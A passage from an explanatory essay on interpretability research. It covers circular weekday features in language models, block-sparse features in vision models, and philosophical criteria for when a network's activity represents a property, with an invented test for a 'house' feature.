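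They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it got only 8 right, about as many as it would by guessing. In Mistral and Llama, the researchers moved the activation vector to another day's position on the circle and replaced everything else in the vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector, which is good evidence that these two models use the circle for this task. But Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

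### Are there places between the days?

In his 2024 note, Olah suggested that continuity could help distinguish one multidimensional feature from several simple ones that occur together. Finding "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, for example, would be some evidence for a single continuous feature. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern in Mistral, where "very early on Monday" was closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" was.

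Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, retested this and concluded that the days are seven separate states arranged in a circle. In Llama 3.1 8B, the time of day moved a weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Moving the vector along the circle hardly changed the model's prediction of when a train would leave, while a change of the same size outside the circle shifted the prediction by one to two hours. The model represents the time of day mostly outside the weekday circle.

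They also moved the vector around the circle at an early layer and recorded how the later layers and the output responded. The response changed little near each day and quickly between days. Part of this pattern came from the scores of the weekday names, but a weaker version remained when the researchers excluded those names. The change was smoother at a layer close to the output.

The same method could test the attribute objection. A researcher could move in small steps from the average vector for cottages to the average for castles. If the model's answers change gradually, it is probably using something like size. If they stay the same and then change suddenly, the model is more likely to treat cottages and castles as separate units. The researcher could also check whether phrases such as "an unusually large cottage" produce vectors in the middle, because a path between two averages can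 include vectors that no real text produces.

### Trees and arches in vision models

Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, begin with the example of a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood, bare or in leaf, a birch or a pine. They argue that a single direction is a poor way to describe a concept that varies in so many ways. Their alternative to an SAE groups directions into blocks. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but all the directions in an active block can vary freely.

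One block in DINOv3, an image model from Meta, responds to arches. Position within the block changes smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top, in viaducts as well as churches. In a model that generates images, another block corresponds to pretzels, and moving through it produces pretzels with different twists.

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026), the paper behind this work, measures how many dimensions each block really uses with a quantity called stable rank:

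$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + \dots}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1^2$ is the amount of activity along the block's most active direction, and the other terms are the amounts along directions at right angles to it. A block with amounts of 4, 2, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 2. In DINOv3, the average stable rank was between two and four, even when each block could use up to 16 dimensions.

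This suggests that most visual concepts in that model need more than one direction. But the method searches for blocks, and it may have merged concepts that an SAE would separate. Fel and colleagues describe any such tool as a hypothesis about how a model's representations are structured. They also think two to four dimensions may be natural for images because images show a three-dimensional world, so the figure may not apply to language.

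If language models work this way, both sides of the attribute argument could be partly right. A block for dwellings could be active only on text about dwellings, with size and age as directions inside it. An ordinary SAE might then find several features for that block, perhaps one for cottages and one for mansions, or a single house feature that ignores the differences between dwellings.

### What philosophers require of a representation

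In machine learning, people often use "representation" for any internal state of a network. Philosophers of cognitive science usually mean something narrower. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property:

1. The activity carries information about the property.
2. The model uses that information to perform its task.
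3. The activity can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory and not as a strict definition. For the first criterion, the amount of information is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a text is about a dwelling, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activation vector. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. If half the test texts are about dwellings, $H(Z)$ is 1 bit, and a probe with a loss of 0.3 bits shows that the vectors contain at least 0.7 bits of information. If only one token in 1,000 refers to a dwelling, $H(Z)$ is about 0.011 bits, and the same loss would show nothing.

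Barez and colleagues point out that information can also be left over from earlier processing, which is why the second criterion requires an intervention. Harding adds that the output must get worse in the expected way. If a researcher removes the information about whether a subject is singular or plural, a model that favored "is" over "are" with 99% probability should then give the two about equal probability. If it instead favors "was" over "were" with 99% probability, the intervention has changed the tense, and the result doesn't show whether the model uses number.

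### Why the feature must be able to be wrong

The earlier tests of specificity and sensitivity count errors relative to a label that a researcher chose. If a house feature is active on barns, the researcher can say that it misrepresents barns as houses, or that it correctly represents "houses or barns". A researcher who always chooses the second kind of description will never find an error, but the resulting label will explain very little. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

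The idea of carrying information doesn't show how a feature could misrepresent something as a house. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske used the term strictly, so that a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. In that sense, a state can't carry false information about a house. Mutual information allows for exceptions because it measures how closely two things are related overall, but it doesn't identify which exceptions are mistakes.

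Harding's solution is to correct the supposed mistake and see whether the model does better. In a made-up example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher changes the activation vector until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, while keeping other probes' outputs about the same. If BERT then rates the sentence as more acceptable, this supports the explanation that it had represented "waltzes" as a verb.

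### A misrepresentation test for the house feature

For a house feature, the test could have four steps. The texts and numbers are invented.

1. Find texts where the feature and the model are both wrong. After "At the casino, the house always keeps a large", the feature has a strength of 6 and the model prefers "garden" to "reserve".
2. Set the feature to the value it should have, which is zero here. Check that several house probes now find no dwelling, and that probes for tense, sentiment and gambling give about the same readings as before.
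3. See whether "reserve" becomes more likely. Making "garden" less likely raises the probability of every other word automatically, so "reserve" should also gain on unrelated words such as "umbrella".
4. Test the opposite mistake. In a text about someone who lives on an old ferry, the feature is inactive and the model answers that the person has no home. Set the feature to its usual strength for dwellings and see whether the answer changes.

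This test needs a matched control more than most tests do, because it uses only texts the model got wrong, and almost any disturbance will improve some of those answers by chance. If correcting the house feature helps in 60 of 100 cases and changing a control feature by the same amount helps in 15, most of the improvement probably comes from the correction. The researcher should also try to cause the mistake by raising the house feature to 6 on casino texts that the model handles correctly.

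Correcting the feature's activity where a label implies it is wrong can help decide between labels. Setting the feature to zero on the casino text should improve the model's answer if the feature represents dwellings, but not if it represents anything that people call a house, because then its activity there is correct. The better label is the one whose corrections more often lead the model to the right answer.

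Sometimes no experiment can show whether a feature represents "house" or "home". The two words occur in such similar texts that a researcher may be unable to change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding accepts that in such cases there may be no fact about which of the two the model represents.

### Maps of Toronto

Not everyone includes the possibility of error among the criteria. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are enough for a state to represent something: the state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour.

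Yetman argues that errors in a representation don't explain failure by themselves. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly works well for a driver who stays on them, and even a perfect map leads to failure if its owner consistently holds it the wrong way round. Similarly, whether the model gives a good answer about houses depends on both the feature and what later layers do with it. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant, but only for the purpose of identifying beliefs.

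A second disagreement is about how many tasks to consider. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, while Yetman wants a representation to explain behaviour across many, just as a map of Toronto should help someone get from any part of the city to any other. By this standard, a feature that only helps the model complete the word "housekeeping" is a poor candidate for representing dwellings. A better one would affect predictions about rooms, answers about where someone lives, and translations of "bungalow".

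Yetman also argues that a state represents something only if it is used for the information it carries about that thing. A printed map carries information about the ink its factory used, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses the map to find out about ink. Similarly, a house feature may be more active in advertisements than in novels and therefore carry information about the kind of text, but it represents the kind of text only if the model uses that information.

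The misrepresentation test would be useful evidence even if there were no possibility of error in Yetman's conditions. It shows whether the model's behaviour depends on the feature in a way that fits one label better than another. Such dependence is close to what Yetman means by exploiting information.

### A house in the text or in the world

Meeting these criteria might show only that the feature represents a property of the text, namely that the text is about a dwelling. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the question of whether language models represent facts about real things or only patterns in how people use words. Harding sets this question aside by studying properties of the input, and Yetman takes no position on it. A feature that is also active on pictures of houses is less likely to represent only patterns in words, but it might still represent only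 a property of the input, because pictures are inputs too.

The feature also represents much less than a sentence does. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes a concept, such as "cat", from a proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat". In "Ann sold the house and Bob bought the boat", features for Ann, Bob, the house and the boat could all be active, but they could be equally active if Bob had sold the house and Ann had bought the boat, so the model also needs a way to represent who did what. The paper describes work suggesting that models do this by giving the vectors for connected things matching values in a particular part of the activation space. A researcher who wants to know what a model represents about a house, such as who owns it, therefore has to look for these connections as well as the house feature.

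### Real parts or useful descriptions

On a realist reading, a house feature is part of how the model works and would exist even if no one had trained an SAE. On the other reading, it is a description that helps people predict what the model will do, whether or not the model contains a corresponding unit.

The best evidence for realism comes from boundaries that the researchers' method did not impose. Gupta and colleagues found a stable region around each day without using an SAE, and their measurements could also have shown the model responding evenly all the way round the circle. If someone found a similar region for dwellings, with sharp changes at the border with barns and hotels, it would be hard to explain as an effect of the method.

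Realists can also point to evidence that models do more than look up memorised answers. Yetman describes an Othello model trained without a quarter of the possible games. When researchers tested it on the full range, 99.98% of its moves were legal. A table of memorised positions would have lacked many of the test positions. This is evidence that the model represents something about the game, though it doesn't show that the features in any particular dictionary are the right ones.

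One argument for reading features as useful descriptions is that different dictionaries divide the same activity in different ways. If two dictionaries predict the model's behaviour equally well, we may not need to decide which is correct, just as a road map and a rail map of the same city can both be good. People can also predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic without knowing how its circuits store numbers. In the two-variable layer, the house feature predicts the model's behaviour on houses, firs and bushes very well, although the model has no house variable.

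Harding mentions the more sceptical possibility that talk of representations in language models is misleading. The only good explanations of the models would then be about vectors and arithmetic, or about which inputs produce which outputs. Harding finds it more plausible that current models do represent properties of language.

For many purposes, the choice between the two readings makes no difference. Someone who wants to find property advertisements in a collection of texts needs only a feature that is active on them. The choice matters in unusual cases, such as a dwelling unlike any in the training text. If later layers use the house feature, the model may make mistakes about the dwelling when that feature is inactive. If they use attributes such as size and material instead, the model may handle the dwelling correctly even when the dictionary has no feature for that kind of house.
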